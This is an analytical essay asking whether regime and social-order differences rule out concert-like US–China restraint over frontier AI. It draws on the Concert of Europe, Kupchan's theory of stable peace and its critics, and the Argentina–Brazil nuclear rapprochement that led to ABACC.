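# Institutionalized restraint, compatible social orders and shared identity as conditions for great-power concerts and for US–China restraint over frontier AI

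## What a great-power concert is and why it is discussed for AI

A great-power concert is an informal arrangement in which the great powers consult regularly, hold back from unilateral gains and settle disputes among themselves by consensus. The model is the Concert of Europe, through which Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia and France managed the continent's affairs after the defeat of Napoleon. Later statesmen repeatedly returned to this model. According to Lascurettes's *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (2017), Franklin Roosevelt used it as a guide when he designed the great-power body that became the United Nations Security Council.

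The American political scientist Charles Kupchan has proposed new concerts that would include both democracies and autocracies. He has also written a theory of how enemies make lasting peace, in which domestic similarity between the former enemies matters a good deal. The United States and China, the two leading states in artificial intelligence, are not very similar domestically. On the face of it, then, his proposals give more reason to hope for restraint between them than his theory does.

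### Anarchy, the security dilemma and the balance of power

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them, so each has to look after its own safety. This leads to the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to defend itself looks threatening to its neighbours. They cannot be sure of its purpose, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if no state wants a war. Jervis (1985), in *From Balance to Concert*, pointed out that from this perspective the puzzle is why wars do not happen more often.

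The dilemma is worse at some times than at others. It eases when states can tell defensive weapons and strategies from offensive ones, and when striking first brings little advantage. It also eases when each side can see what the other is doing early enough to respond. Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game between two players, to show how much the stakes matter. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Writing a player's own move first, the player's preferences run:

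DC > CC > DD > CD

Each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates (DC) and worst by cooperating with a partner who cheats (CD). In a single round, defecting gives a better result whatever the other player does, so two sensible players end up in mutual defection (DD), although both would have preferred mutual cooperation (CC). Repetition changes this because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. Cooperation is also more likely when DC is only a little better than CC, CD is only slightly worse than DD, and DD is much worse than CC. Two pairs of states can therefore rank the outcomes identically but have very different prospects for cooperation.

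States usually live with anarchy through a balance of power. Showalter, in *Concert of Europe*, describes this as a fairly stable equilibrium that states maintain by combining against any state or alliance that tries to dominate the rest. In eighteenth-century Europe, the standard example, rulers took roughly what their means allowed. A balance of power produces some moderation, since winners tend to go easy on losers who may later become allies. But this moderation comes from outside, from what other states are doing or might do. Jervis argued that for the balance to work, states must be free to ally with anyone on the basis of short-run interest and must regard war as a legitimate tool.

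Realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by power and self-interest, doubt that great powers can do much better than this. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system. Some realists go further and deny that the Concert of Europe was ever more than high-minded talk. Lascurettes, who surveyed the historical literature, thinks the historical record contradicts them, because leaders after 1815 spoke and acted quite differently from what realist theory would predict.

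### How a concert differs from its neighbours

A concert adds self-restraint to a balance of power. Its members pass up gains because they expect the others to do the same. In 1830, for example, the Belgians broke away from the Netherlands with French support, and France had a chance to expand its influence on its northern border. In the eighteenth century, France would probably have taken that chance, and its rivals would have formed a coalition against it. Instead, the five powers conferred in London, accepted an independent Belgian monarchy and agreed that any further change would need the approval of all five.

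The members of an alliance promise to help one another against some other state, while a concert deals with the conduct of its own members. France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894, when both felt isolated by the treaties that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had arranged. France was a republic and Russia an autocracy, but this difference evidently did not prevent a military pact. The Concert of Europe grew out of a wartime alliance against France, but it plainly stopped being an alliance against France in 1818, when the victors let France in.

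Collective security is more ambitious than either. All members pledge to oppose any aggressor. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, is the best-known attempt. As *Foreign Policy*'s *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (2025) observes, the scheme assumes that aggressors will be easy to identify and that everybody else will agree on who they are. When Italy attacked Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, the League voted for sanctions but left out oil. Kissinger, in *Diplomacy*, holds that collective security has never defeated an aggression involving a major power. Members of a concert instead take disputes case by case, without an automatic pledge to oppose aggressors, and look for a settlement they can all accept.

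The most careful definition comes from Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics*. Humphreys builds an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model against which to compare real cases. His concert is an institution in the loose sense of shared norms and procedures. It operates under anarchy, among great powers that recognise one another as such, and it aims to make war among them rarer and less severe by accommodating their competing interests. Several things follow that matter for the United States and China:

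- Two members are enough.
- Competition continues, and war remains possible.
- The members need some interests in common and some in conflict, and they must be willing to give ground on the less important ones.
- They do not need a common identity. If they developed one, Humphreys says, the concert would turn into a security community, a closer bond in which war is no longer on the table.

Jervis set a much stricter condition. He wrote that concerts arise only after a major war against a state that sought to dominate the system. Such a war leaves the victors with ties to one another, a shared fear of the defeated state and a vivid sense of how destructive fighting is. If he is right, a concert between Washington and Beijing is unlikely without a catastrophe first. Humphreys objects that this definition seems to exclude building a concert to prevent such a war.

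The evidence behind Jervis's rule is also thin. He counted three concerts, in 1815–1854, 1919–1920 and 1945–1946, and conceded that the last two may never really have existed. Miller (1994), in *Explaining the emergence of great power concerts*, recognises only the first. One solid case and two doubtful ones cannot show that a concert is unable to form in any other way. Jervis's account of the mechanism deserves more weight than the rule, because it implies that any other way of forming a concert would also have to produce a strong, shared belief that failing to cooperate would be terrible.

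### The Concert of Europe in outline

The Concert dates from November 1815, when Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Quadruple Alliance, a treaty that committed them to meet periodically to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. France became the fifth member in 1818, at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle. The Concert had no permanent staff and hardly any written procedure. Lascurettes counts 26 meetings over the century, most of them conferences of ambassadors rather than gatherings of rulers and foreign ministers.

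Historians agree much less about when it ended:

- Some put the end in the early 1820s, when the powers fell out over whether to suppress liberal revolutions. Jervis does not go that far, but he thinks the Concert kept its strongest form only until 1822.
- Kupchan dates the collapse to the years after 1848, when revolutions swept the continent.
- Most scholars, according to Miller, choose the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia. Lascurettes combines the two mid-century events: the revolutions did the fatal damage and the war made it obvious.
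- A minority extend the Concert to 1914, because the powers went on holding conferences until then.

The date chosen for the Concert's end affects what we can learn from it about regime type, meaning the form of a state's government. If the Concert ended by 1822, a quarrel between more liberal and more conservative governments destroyed it within a decade. If it lasted until 1848 or 1854, those governments cooperated for a generation without resolving the quarrel. The later dates look better supported, since the powers settled the Belgian crisis and others well after the split. Advocates can also overstate how long the Concert kept the peace. Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, a short version of Kupchan's 2021 proposal, credits it with preserving peace for half a century, but the Crimean War began in 1853, 38 years after the Concert began.

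### Kupchan's four works

Kupchan teaches at Georgetown University and is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, he and his brother Clifford argued in "Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe" that a concert of the major powers could manage Europe's security.

In *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan (2010) compared twenty historical cases and traced lasting peace between former rivals to institutionalized restraint, compatible social orders and cultural commonality. He argued that peace does not require democracy, and advised Washington to judge other states by their statecraft rather than their domestic institutions.

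In 2021, Kupchan and Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a six-member global concert in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. The New Statesman (2021) lists the members as the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and the European Union. *Bringing Order to Anarchy* (Kupchan, 2026) expands the idea into a network of concerts, or high-level steering groups, that bring together states with different ideologies.

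None of these works is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work to build their successors. In a September 2026 interview, Georgetown SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, Kupchan counted himself among the professors who know diplomacy well and have had "scant exposure to AI". Applying his theory to AI therefore extends it and needs a separate defence.

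### Why frontier AI raises the question

American and Chinese companies build the leading AI systems, and their governments regard each other as rivals. No higher authority could order either government to slow down or verify that it had, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. This leaves the two governments in a security dilemma. If one backs a large new training run because it fears falling behind, the other sees a rival about to pull ahead. It cannot easily tell whether the purpose is defensive or offensive, since the same general-purpose model may serve both, so it speeds up as well.

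The payoffs could also be unfavourable. If leaders believe that the first country to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive and permanent advantage, cheating on an agreement looks very attractive and being cheated looks unbearable. Cooperation is least likely in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If leaders instead believe that an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster for both countries, restraint becomes more attractive. Much therefore depends on leaders' beliefs, which can change.

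The other arrangements do not fit the problem well. An alliance needs a third party to oppose. Collective security offers little when the state to be restrained is one of the two strongest, because only its rival could enforce the rule. A balance of power is possible, but between two AI powers it would mostly consist of each racing to keep up with the other. A concert at least addresses the problem of how rivals with no authority above them might restrain themselves.

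"Concert-like restraint" is a more accurate term than "concert" for what people have in mind. It means regular consultation and mutual forbearance among the leading AI powers on building or using frontier AI, without an authority above them. This is narrower than what the five powers attempted after 1815, because it covers one technology rather than a continent's whole political order. It may be harder in one respect, because a training run, unlike a change of borders, is not visible to everyone.

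The question is whether the differences in regime type and social order between the United States and China rule out concert-like restraint over frontier AI. Social order here means how power is distributed among classes and among ethnic, racial and religious groups, and how production and commerce are organised.

The claim that such differences rule out restraint is easily confused with the weaker claim that they make it harder, but the two need different evidence. The first makes similarity a necessary condition, so a single clear case of sustained restraint between comparably dissimilar powers would refute it. The weaker claim is about likelihood, and one success would not refute it, just as one long-lived smoker does not refute the link between smoking and cancer. Testing it requires comparing how often similar and dissimilar pairs of states have managed restraint, and checking whether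 something else explains the difference.

If the differences between the two countries rule out restraint, diplomacy on frontier AI is wasted effort until one of them changes domestically. If the differences only make restraint harder, negotiators have to work out which ones are the obstacles and what might compensate for them, such as better verification or a narrower agreement.

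## Stable peace: its degrees, its stages and its proposed causes

Kupchan's theory of how enemies become friends is about stable peace, which is deeper than a concert. He defines a zone of stable peace as a group of states in close strategic contact among which war has become unthinkable. The requirement of contact rules out trivial cases such as Paraguay and Mauritius, which will never fight each other because they have so little to do with each other.

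It is hard to observe whether a war is unthinkable, so he looks for more concrete signs:

- The states leave their common borders undefended, or pull their forces out of contested areas.
- They have no plans for war against one another.
- They do not mind, or even welcome, increases in one another's defence spending.
- They set up joint political institutions.
- Their elites, and eventually their publics, think war among them extremely unlikely.

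A long absence of war does not by itself count as stable peace. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war from the late 1940s to the early 1990s, but both kept war plans ready, and Kupchan credits this "long peace" mainly to deterrence. Brazil and Argentina last fought in the 1820s yet distrusted each other until the 1980s. Kupchan also excludes alliances against a passing threat, unions that one member imposed by force, and peace that followed conquest and occupation, such as America's reconciliation with Germany and Japan after 1945.

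He relaxes the standard for the Concert of Europe and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Some rivalry survived in both, and he concedes that war among the Concert's members was never entirely unthinkable.

### Rapprochement, security community and union

Stable peace comes in three degrees. Kupchan illustrates them with feudal lords who first stop plundering each other, then form a league, and finally merge their lands into one state.

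| | Rapprochement | Security community | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Each state defines its own, and they are congruent | The members define them jointly | There is one set of interests |
| Identity | Separate but compatible | Shared | Common |
| Rules | Tacit understandings only | Agreed rules, often in a charter | A constitution, including rules for making rules |
| Foreign policy | Separate | Separate towards outsiders | Largely in central hands |

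In the ideal sequence, states pass through all three stages, but many stop at the first or second. Kupchan does not claim to know why, but he suggests that large and diverse groups tend to stop at security community, while small and similar ones go on to union.

Even rapprochement is a demanding standard, because the former rivals must no longer see each other as a geopolitical threat. By contrast, the members of a concert, as Humphreys defines it, still compete and may still go to war.

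### The four phases, and Britain and the United States

Kupchan divides the path from rivalry to stable peace into four phases. His main example is the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906.

**Unilateral accommodation.** A state with more enemies than it can handle tries to end one of these rivalries by making a concession. The concession has to be unambiguous and give up something valuable, and should preferably be hard to reverse, because a state planning an attack would be unwilling to make it.

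A hypothetical example shows why it matters that a concession requires sacrifice. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is well disposed. A well-disposed rival would make such a concession 50% of the time, and a hostile one 5% of the time. If the rival makes the concession, the government should raise its estimate to about 71%. A friendly speech should hardly change the estimate, because both kinds of rival are about equally likely to give one.

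Kupchan finds that the stronger state usually moves first. A weak state's concession looks like submission, while a strong state's looks like a choice.

In 1895, Britain and Venezuela were disputing the border of British Guiana, a British colony. The United States demanded arbitration under the Monroe Doctrine, its claim to a say in what European powers did in the western hemisphere. Kupchan said in a 2010 talk that the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused, and Congress began to talk of war. The Admiralty then told the cabinet that it did not have the ships to fight the United States, and Salisbury gave way. At that point, Britain wanted only to reduce its commitments in the region and was not planning a lasting friendship.

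**Reciprocal restraint.** If the rival responds in kind, the two sides begin trading concessions regularly, and each forms a view of the other's broader motives. In a rapprochement, each state limits its own conduct (self-binding). In security communities and unions, states also constrain one another through pacts, rules or joint institutions (co-binding). Kupchan thinks the security dilemma can run in reverse at this stage, as each side's actions make the other feel safer.

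From 1896 to 1898, Britain and the United States tested each other on lesser disputes, such as fishing rights in the Bering Sea. They left the hardest issues for later: the border between Alaska and Canada, and a canal across Central America, which a treaty with Britain barred the United States from building. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Britain was the only country that supported it.

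The case illustrates this phase least well. Kupchan says Washington began making concessions in return, but his clearest example is a British concession, the agreement to the canal. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* describes the disputes over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska as three complete diplomatic victories for the United States. Britain conceded repeatedly and the relationship improved, but it is less clear that the restraint was mutual.

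During **societal integration**, officials, companies and ordinary citizens from the two sides interact much more. Groups that benefit from closer ties lobby for more of them, and each side comes to trust the other's political system as well as its current policy. Kupchan insists that trade helps only after diplomacy has calmed the rivalry.

The British cabinet had kept its early naval withdrawals quiet because it expected an outcry from Parliament and the public. After 1898, it began to seek public support. Business leaders founded an Anglo-American chamber of commerce, new shipping lines opened, and friendship became a theme in magazines and the theatre.

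**New narratives.** Politicians and writers change how they describe the other country, until the public no longer thinks of it as an enemy. British writers started to call Americans their Anglo-Saxon brethren, and by 1902 or 1903 Theodore Roosevelt was describing war with Britain as a kind of civil war. The British government stopped planning for war with the United States in 1904, and its last regular troops left Canada in 1906. The Anglo-American case was a success by Kupchan's own indicators.

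The phases followed one another less neatly than Kupchan's sequence suggests. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* dates the treaty that secured the American right to a canal to 1901 and the Alaskan settlement to 1903. Two of the biggest concessions therefore came after newspapers had started to write about Anglo-Saxon kinship. This does not refute the sequence, which Kupchan calls an ideal type, but it makes it harder to say which phase caused which.

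### What is supposed to cause stable peace

The phases describe how peace develops. Kupchan's causal claim is about when it can, and his three conditions matter at different points.

Institutionalized restraint, meaning checks on rulers at home, matters most in the first two phases. It makes concessions abroad more likely and easier to believe. Kupchan considers it helpful, but he considers strategic restraint, the withholding of power in foreign policy, necessary. He finds that autocracies sometimes exercise strategic restraint without any checks at home.

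Compatible social orders matter mainly in the third phase. Once two societies begin to integrate, powerful groups that stand to lose from integration will try to stop it. Kupchan considers compatible social orders a necessary condition.

Cultural commonality is an overlap in practices and symbols that come mainly from ethnicity, race and religion. It influences which enemy a government chooses to approach at the start, and it supplies material for the new narratives at the end. Kupchan calls it necessary too.

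Kupchan treats compatible social orders as necessary for finishing the process, but says that states without them can still start it. China and the Soviet Union, for example, built a close partnership in the 1950s before their differences broke it up. On his account, dissimilar states can therefore get through some of the early phases and may stay there for years.

The three conditions are not sufficient even together. Something has to set the process off, and Kupchan names three triggers:

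- **Strategic need.** A government faces threats that it lacks the resources to meet. Sometimes the pressure is domestic. In Brazil in 1979, moderates in the military regime wanted calmer relations with Argentina in order to weaken hardliners in the security services.
- **A restrained leading power.** The strongest state in the region is willing to hold back, so its neighbours have less reason to unite against it. Kupchan finds this often but not always.
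- **Political entrepreneurs.** Some leaders accept the risk of looking weak at home. They often appear after a war, a revolution or a change of government. Burton, in *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain*, thinks the rapprochement could hardly have succeeded on the American side without Roosevelt.

Kupchan sometimes states the claim more weakly. In the book's opening chapter, available as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, he calls compatible social orders and cultural commonality necessary conditions. Some pages later, in his advice to policy makers, he calls compatible social orders "a key facilitator" and states with a common heritage "better candidates" for stable peace. The later wording implies that these conditions make stable peace more likely, not that it is impossible without them.

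### The twenty cases

Kupchan chose cases that differ in outcome, region, period, regime type, social order and culture. He preferred to cover many cases briefly rather than a few in depth.

| Type | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rapprochement | Britain and the United States (1895–1906); Norway and Sweden (1905–1935); Argentina and Brazil (1979–1998) | Britain and Japan (1902–1923); China and the Soviet Union (1949–1960) |
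| Security community | Concert of Europe (1815–1848); European Community (1949–1963); ASEAN (from 1967) | Breakdown of the Concert (1848–1853); Gulf Cooperation Council (from 1981) |
| Union | Swiss Confederation (1291–1848); Iroquois Confederation (1450–1777); United Arab Emirates (from 1971); United States (1789); Italy (1861); Germany (1871) | United Arab Republic of Egypt and Syria (1958–1961); Senegal and Gambia (1982–1989); American Civil War (1861); Singapore's expulsion from Malaysia (1965) |

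That makes twelve successes and eight failures. The Concert and the United States each appear twice, once for forming and once for falling apart, so the cases cover eighteen separate groups of states. Half of the cases are unions, and five of those ten get only cursory treatment at the end of a chapter. Only three cases are successful rapprochements, the degree most relevant to two large rivals that have no intention of merging.

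### What would refute a necessary condition

Kupchan rejects the idea that peace requires democracy by citing the Concert, ASEAN, the Iroquois, the Emirates and the German Kingdom as zones of stable peace that arose without liberal democracy. He treats these clear exceptions as enough to refute a necessary condition, so his own two necessary conditions have to pass the same test.

Only the twelve successes can test whether Kupchan's proposed conditions are necessary. A failure between dissimilar states fits his theory but also many others, and a failure between similar states shows only that similarity is not sufficient. Even if all twelve successes met the conditions, that would not prove very much. If one stable peace in ten arose without cultural commonality, a random sample of twelve would still contain no exception about 28% of the time, and Kupchan's sample is not random.

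Kupchan excludes the peace between the United States and Japan because it followed defeat and occupation, which is reasonable in a book about how rivals make peace voluntarily. But war between the two countries is about as unthinkable today as war between the United States and Britain, although Americans and Japanese differ in ethnicity, race and religion. The occupation did not remove those differences, and the peace has lasted for decades anyway. Cultural commonality therefore does not seem necessary for keeping a stable peace, though at most it could be necessary for reaching one by consent.

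Kupchan's argument that governments tend to approach enemies who seem culturally close raises a further problem. If this is right, culturally distant rivals will seldom attempt peace, and few will succeed even if distance does not hinder those who try. The most informative evidence therefore comes from attempts by dissimilar pairs. The two obvious ones among the rapprochements are Britain with Japan and China with the Soviet Union. Both failed, which counts in Kupchan's favour, but there are only two.

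### The dispute over method

Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012) criticized the book's method in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*, a set of reviews that the scholarly network H-Diplo published with Kupchan's reply.

Seva Gunitsky, the harshest of the reviewers, pointed out that the book omits a large group of failures. Kupchan includes peace processes that began and later collapsed, but not concessions that went unanswered or led straight to war, or rivalries in which nobody tried to make peace. His twenty cases do not include the Munich agreement of 1938, a notorious failed concession in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

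This objection weakens Kupchan's advice more than his claim about necessary conditions. We cannot judge whether a concession is worth the risk without knowing how often concessions fail, and we cannot learn that from the book. Kupchan says a government should make a concession only if it has some reason to believe that its rival is not bent on conquest, but it is unclear how the government would know. Martha Finnemore raised a similar difficulty at an event described in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, when she asked how leaders can tell that conciliation has become a strategic necessity.

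Gunitsky also noticed that the state making the first concession must be in enough trouble to need a friend, yet strong enough that the concession does not look desperate. He thinks this is possible but rare. In the British case, Washington could easily have concluded that Britain had no choice. Britain was the stronger power worldwide but the weaker one in the western hemisphere, and Salisbury backed down after learning that he lacked the ships.

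Stacie Goddard and Greg Anderson thought the theory was too broad to be proved wrong. Goddard doubted that German unification was simply a deeper version of the peace between Argentina and Brazil. She also found "strategic necessity" so loose a term that it came close to meaning that states make friends when it is in their interest. If peace can come from interests as well as identity, she argued, it is hard to imagine a case that would not fit. Anderson made much the same criticism of the English School, the tradition in international relations to which Kupchan attaches the book, and wondered what it could not explain.

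Goddard's best evidence comes from comparing two of the cases. In the Anglo-American case, she argued, strategic need explains nearly all of the friendship and Anglo-Saxon kinship added little. In the Anglo-Japanese case, strategic need also favoured friendship, but Kupchan blames race for the failure. Goddard suggested instead that Britain dropped Japan to please the United States, which disliked the alliance. A theory that can emphasise interests in one case and identity in another needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when each will dominate. Kupchan's assignment of conditions to phases partly provides one, but it doesn't predict the outcome when strategic need favours friendship and cultural distance hinders it.

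"Too broad to fail" is still an overstatement, because a claim that two conditions are necessary is easy to refute in principle. In practice, though, a defender can rescue the claim by redescribing an awkward case, either by finding some cultural commonality after the peace has formed or by deciding that the peace was not really stable. To prevent this, someone would have to judge how similar the states were before knowing the outcome.

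In his reply to Taliaferro and colleagues, Kupchan conceded that the theory was not parsimonious, that strategic necessity took several forms, and that he had not fully explained why some groups of states went further than others. He defended the book's breadth by saying that he had started from a problem rather than a theory, and that cases from very different times and places had turned out to be strikingly alike.

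Kupchan was less patient with Gunitsky, who had argued, among other things, that the Concert of Europe lacked both supposedly necessary conditions. He replied that this critique covered only three of his twenty cases and ran to four paragraphs. That reply is a decent defence of a general tendency but not of a necessary condition. He also did not answer the point about failed concessions.

The weaker version of the theory is easier to defend, and it fits Kupchan's stated aims. In the Council on Foreign Relations excerpt, he writes that he is not testing a determinate model or predicting where peace will form. On the weaker version, the twenty cases give some reason to think that differences in social order and culture make lasting friendship less likely, but they cannot show by how much.

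## Institutionalized restraint: checks at home and forbearance abroad

In Kupchan's theory, strategic restraint abroad is necessary for peace, while institutionalized restraint at home is only helpful. On this view, a one-party state can lack parliaments and courts that check its rulers and still show the restraint abroad that peace requires.

Kupchan himself sometimes conflates checks at home with forbearance abroad. He writes that peace depends on governments controlling themselves "by embracing institutionalized restraint", but shortly afterwards he lists autocracies that held back abroad without any such institutions at home.

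The claim that strategic restraint is necessary for a stable peace is also true to some extent by definition. Kupchan recognises such a peace partly by undefended borders and the absence of war plans, which are themselves forms of strategic restraint. It is more useful to ask what leads governments to hold back, and how much domestic checks contribute.

### Four ways that checks at home might help

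Kupchan thinks liberal democracies have an advantage in making peace, and he traces it to four features of their institutions.

Checks at home could restrain a state abroad most obviously by dividing power. A leader who needs the consent of a parliament and the courts has less freedom in all policy, including foreign policy. Kupchan adds that leaders who are used to following rules at home will be more inclined to set up rules abroad. The argument from divided power assumes that the bodies checking the leader are more cautious than the leader, which is not always true. During the Venezuelan dispute of 1895, members of the US Congress were the ones talking of war with Britain.

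Democracies are also transparent. Elections, legislative debates and a free press let a rival watch how a government reaches its decisions. If the government only wants security, the rival has a good chance of finding out.

Voters can also punish a leader who goes back on a declared policy, which gives other governments more reason to believe the policy will last. Kupchan thinks this credibility matters most to a weak state dealing with a strong one, because the weak state has more to lose if it lowers its guard and the promise turns out to be false.

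Finally, democracies can adapt. Any government that makes a concession to an old enemy risks looking cowardly, but Kupchan argues that elected leaders cope better because they do not need a foreign enemy to justify their rule. They can also recruit the groups that stand to gain from peace, and a single hostile group is less likely to hold a veto.

These advantages partly conflict. A political system that can easily abandon confrontation can presumably abandon friendship too, so adaptability somewhat reduces credibility. Divided power can also make a government less adaptable, because each additional body that must consent gives opponents of a concession another chance to block it. It is therefore hard to tell from theory alone whether more checks produce more restraint.

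Kupchan thinks a state can have such checks without elections. Prussia and the Italian kingdom of Piedmont adopted constitutions after the revolutions of 1848, and he believes this reassured their smaller neighbours that unification would be a merger by consent. Prussia is a doubtful example because, as Goddard notes in the reviews by Taliaferro and colleagues, many historians describe its unification of Germany as coercive. The Iroquois are a better example, because they built their confederation on their communities' existing customs of consensual government.

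### Self-binding and co-binding

Brazil practiced both self-binding, in which a state limits its own conduct, and co-binding, in which states limit one another's. Its self-binding came in September 1990, in two steps that no agreement with Argentina required. President Fernando Collor sealed a shaft at Cachimbo, an Amazon site that the press had linked to preparations for a nuclear test, and then announced at the United Nations that Brazil renounced nuclear explosions, even for peaceful purposes such as engineering works. Co-binding followed in July 1991, when Brazil and Argentina agreed to create a joint agency that would send Argentine inspectors into Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors into Argentine ones.

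A government can undo self-binding on its own, and its rival may not notice. Brazil, for example, could have dug another shaft. It is harder to leave a joint inspection agency quietly, and a state that leaves can no longer see what the other side is doing. Other forms of co-binding include decisions by consensus, procedures for setting disputes aside, and arrangements that spread military strength or wealth more evenly.

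Kupchan draws on the political scientist John Ikenberry, who argues that a strong state accepts such limits as an investment. It gives up some of what it could take now, and in return weaker states accept an order that is likely to last.

Goddard questioned whether self-binding and co-binding belong together or are separate processes that lead to different kinds of peace. Kupchan associates co-binding with security communities and unions, yet he counts Argentina and Brazil as a rapprochement, even though their inspection agency is a very clear example of co-binding. The two countries were also cooperating outside nuclear matters, since they were forming the trade bloc Mercosur in 1991, but their example still suggests that rivals can bind each other tightly in one dangerous field before they have a shared identity. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, which might be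 able to reach an agreement on frontier AI without first becoming friends.

### Autocracies that held back

Kupchan lists several states that practised strategic restraint without checks at home: the three absolute monarchies in the Concert of Europe, the Soviet Union and China in the 1950s, Indonesia in 1966 and Brazil in 1979. These examples show that autocracies can exercise restraint, but not how often they do, because Kupchan does not count the autocracies that faced similar pressures and chose confrontation.

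Argentina's military government made peace with Brazil, but it also came close to war with Chile in 1978 and seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Its domestic institutions can hardly explain why it was restrained towards Brazil but not towards Chile or Britain. Its strategic position explains more, since a government with several enemies has good reason to reduce their number. Domestic checks do not guarantee restraint either. Kupchan himself cites the continuing rivalry between Greece and Turkey as evidence that democracy is not sufficient for stable peace.

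### Argentina and Brazil under military rule

In the 1970s, the armed forces of Argentina and Brazil had plans for war with each other. Their governments were also quarrelling over the Paraná River, where Brazil was building the Itaipu dam a few miles from the Argentine border. Both had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. By about 1978, both were working on uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, which can supply either power stations or bombs, some of it beyond the reach of international inspectors.

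Argentina and Brazil settled their river dispute in 1979. In May 1980, João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than four decades, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Generals ruled both countries at the time. Reconciliation began before the two countries were democratic or economically interdependent, as Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) point out in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, a volume of recollections by former officials.

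Both governments were weak. Argentina had its conflict with Chile and a failing economy, and Brazil had rising inflation and a large foreign debt. Both also resented US efforts under Jimmy Carter to deny them nuclear technology. In 1977 the United States persuaded West Germany not to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, concludes that the military on both sides saw cooperation as protection against such pressure.

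The idea of mutual inspection also predated civilian rule. Paul Findley, an American congressman, proposed it to both governments in 1977. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan at once, but the Argentines thought something like it might be useful.

Brazil's military government later revived part of Findley's proposal, as the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* describes. In November 1983, Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium. Its military president had told Figueiredo in a personal letter beforehand, and Figueiredo congratulated him. On 3 December, days before Argentina returned to civilian rule, Brazil's foreign minister suggested to his future Argentine counterpart that the two countries jointly declare that they would not build nuclear explosives.

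The Wilson Center's documents show that Argentina and Brazil held serious nuclear talks before both were democracies, contrary to what scholars had assumed. Argentina's new president, Raúl Alfonsín, accepted the idea of a joint declaration, and Brazil's president, Figueiredo, liked it. But some Brazilian officials had doubts about the timing and about how others might interpret the declaration. The presidents planned to issue it when they met but never did.

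### After the return to civilian rule

Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985 under José Sarney. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, Argentina proposed mutual inspections that year, but Sarney's government would agree only to a working group.

Elected politicians did not always favour restraint. In September 1985, the press quoted Brazil's army minister supporting nuclear weapons. According to the chronology in Mallea and colleagues, the majority leader in Brazil's Congress and the president of its Senate then also spoke in favour of an atomic bomb. The following month, a Brazilian air force plane left its route to Chile and flew twice over Pilcaniyeu, the Argentine enrichment plant.

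The presidents built confidence through visits. Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September, before announcing publicly that Brazil could enrich uranium too, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín. In April 1988, he showed Alfonsín the Brazilian plant at Aramar. The working group became a permanent committee that met every 120 days.

Opposition candidates then won the presidency in both countries, and some people feared the new leaders would abandon the understanding. Instead, Carlos Menem and Collor agreed on a common system of inspections in November 1990. The following July, they set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it.

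ABACC is still the only agency of its kind. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, describes how it works. Each country appoints two of its four commissioners and pays half of its budget of about $5 million a year. Most inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, so they know the equipment well. In 2020, they carried out 114 inspections across 77 sites, weighing, measuring and sampling nuclear material to check that none was going into weapons.

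| Who governed | What the two countries did |
|---|---|
| Military governments in both (1979–1983) | Settled the river dispute; agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy; Argentina gave Brazil private notice of its enrichment plant |
| Civilians in Argentina, the military in Brazil (December 1983–March 1985) | Discussed renouncing nuclear explosives, without a declaration |
| Civilians in both (from March 1985) | Exchanged presidential visits to secret plants; created a permanent committee; renounced nuclear explosions; set up ABACC; joined the NPT in the 1990s |

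The military governments ended the worst of the quarrel and began nuclear cooperation, but nearly all the verification came after the return to civilian rule. This fits Kupchan's view that checks at home are helpful but unnecessary. The timing alone doesn't show that democracy caused the inspections, however. Money was also short, foreign pressure continued, and six years passed between Argentina's proposal to Sarney's government and the creation of ABACC.

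Restraint abroad also helped to create checks at home. Spektor reports the view that Alfonsín wanted international commitments because they would help him control his armed forces, and finds that the joint presidential statements helped restore civilian control over both nuclear programmes.

How far the case applies to more dangerous rivalries depends on how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other. Kupchan treats their relationship as a security dilemma. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded instead that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor likewise found no sign that either government seriously feared the other would soon have a bomb. Argentina chose to be patient when it learned about the Cachimbo shafts, which Brazil continued to deny until 1990.

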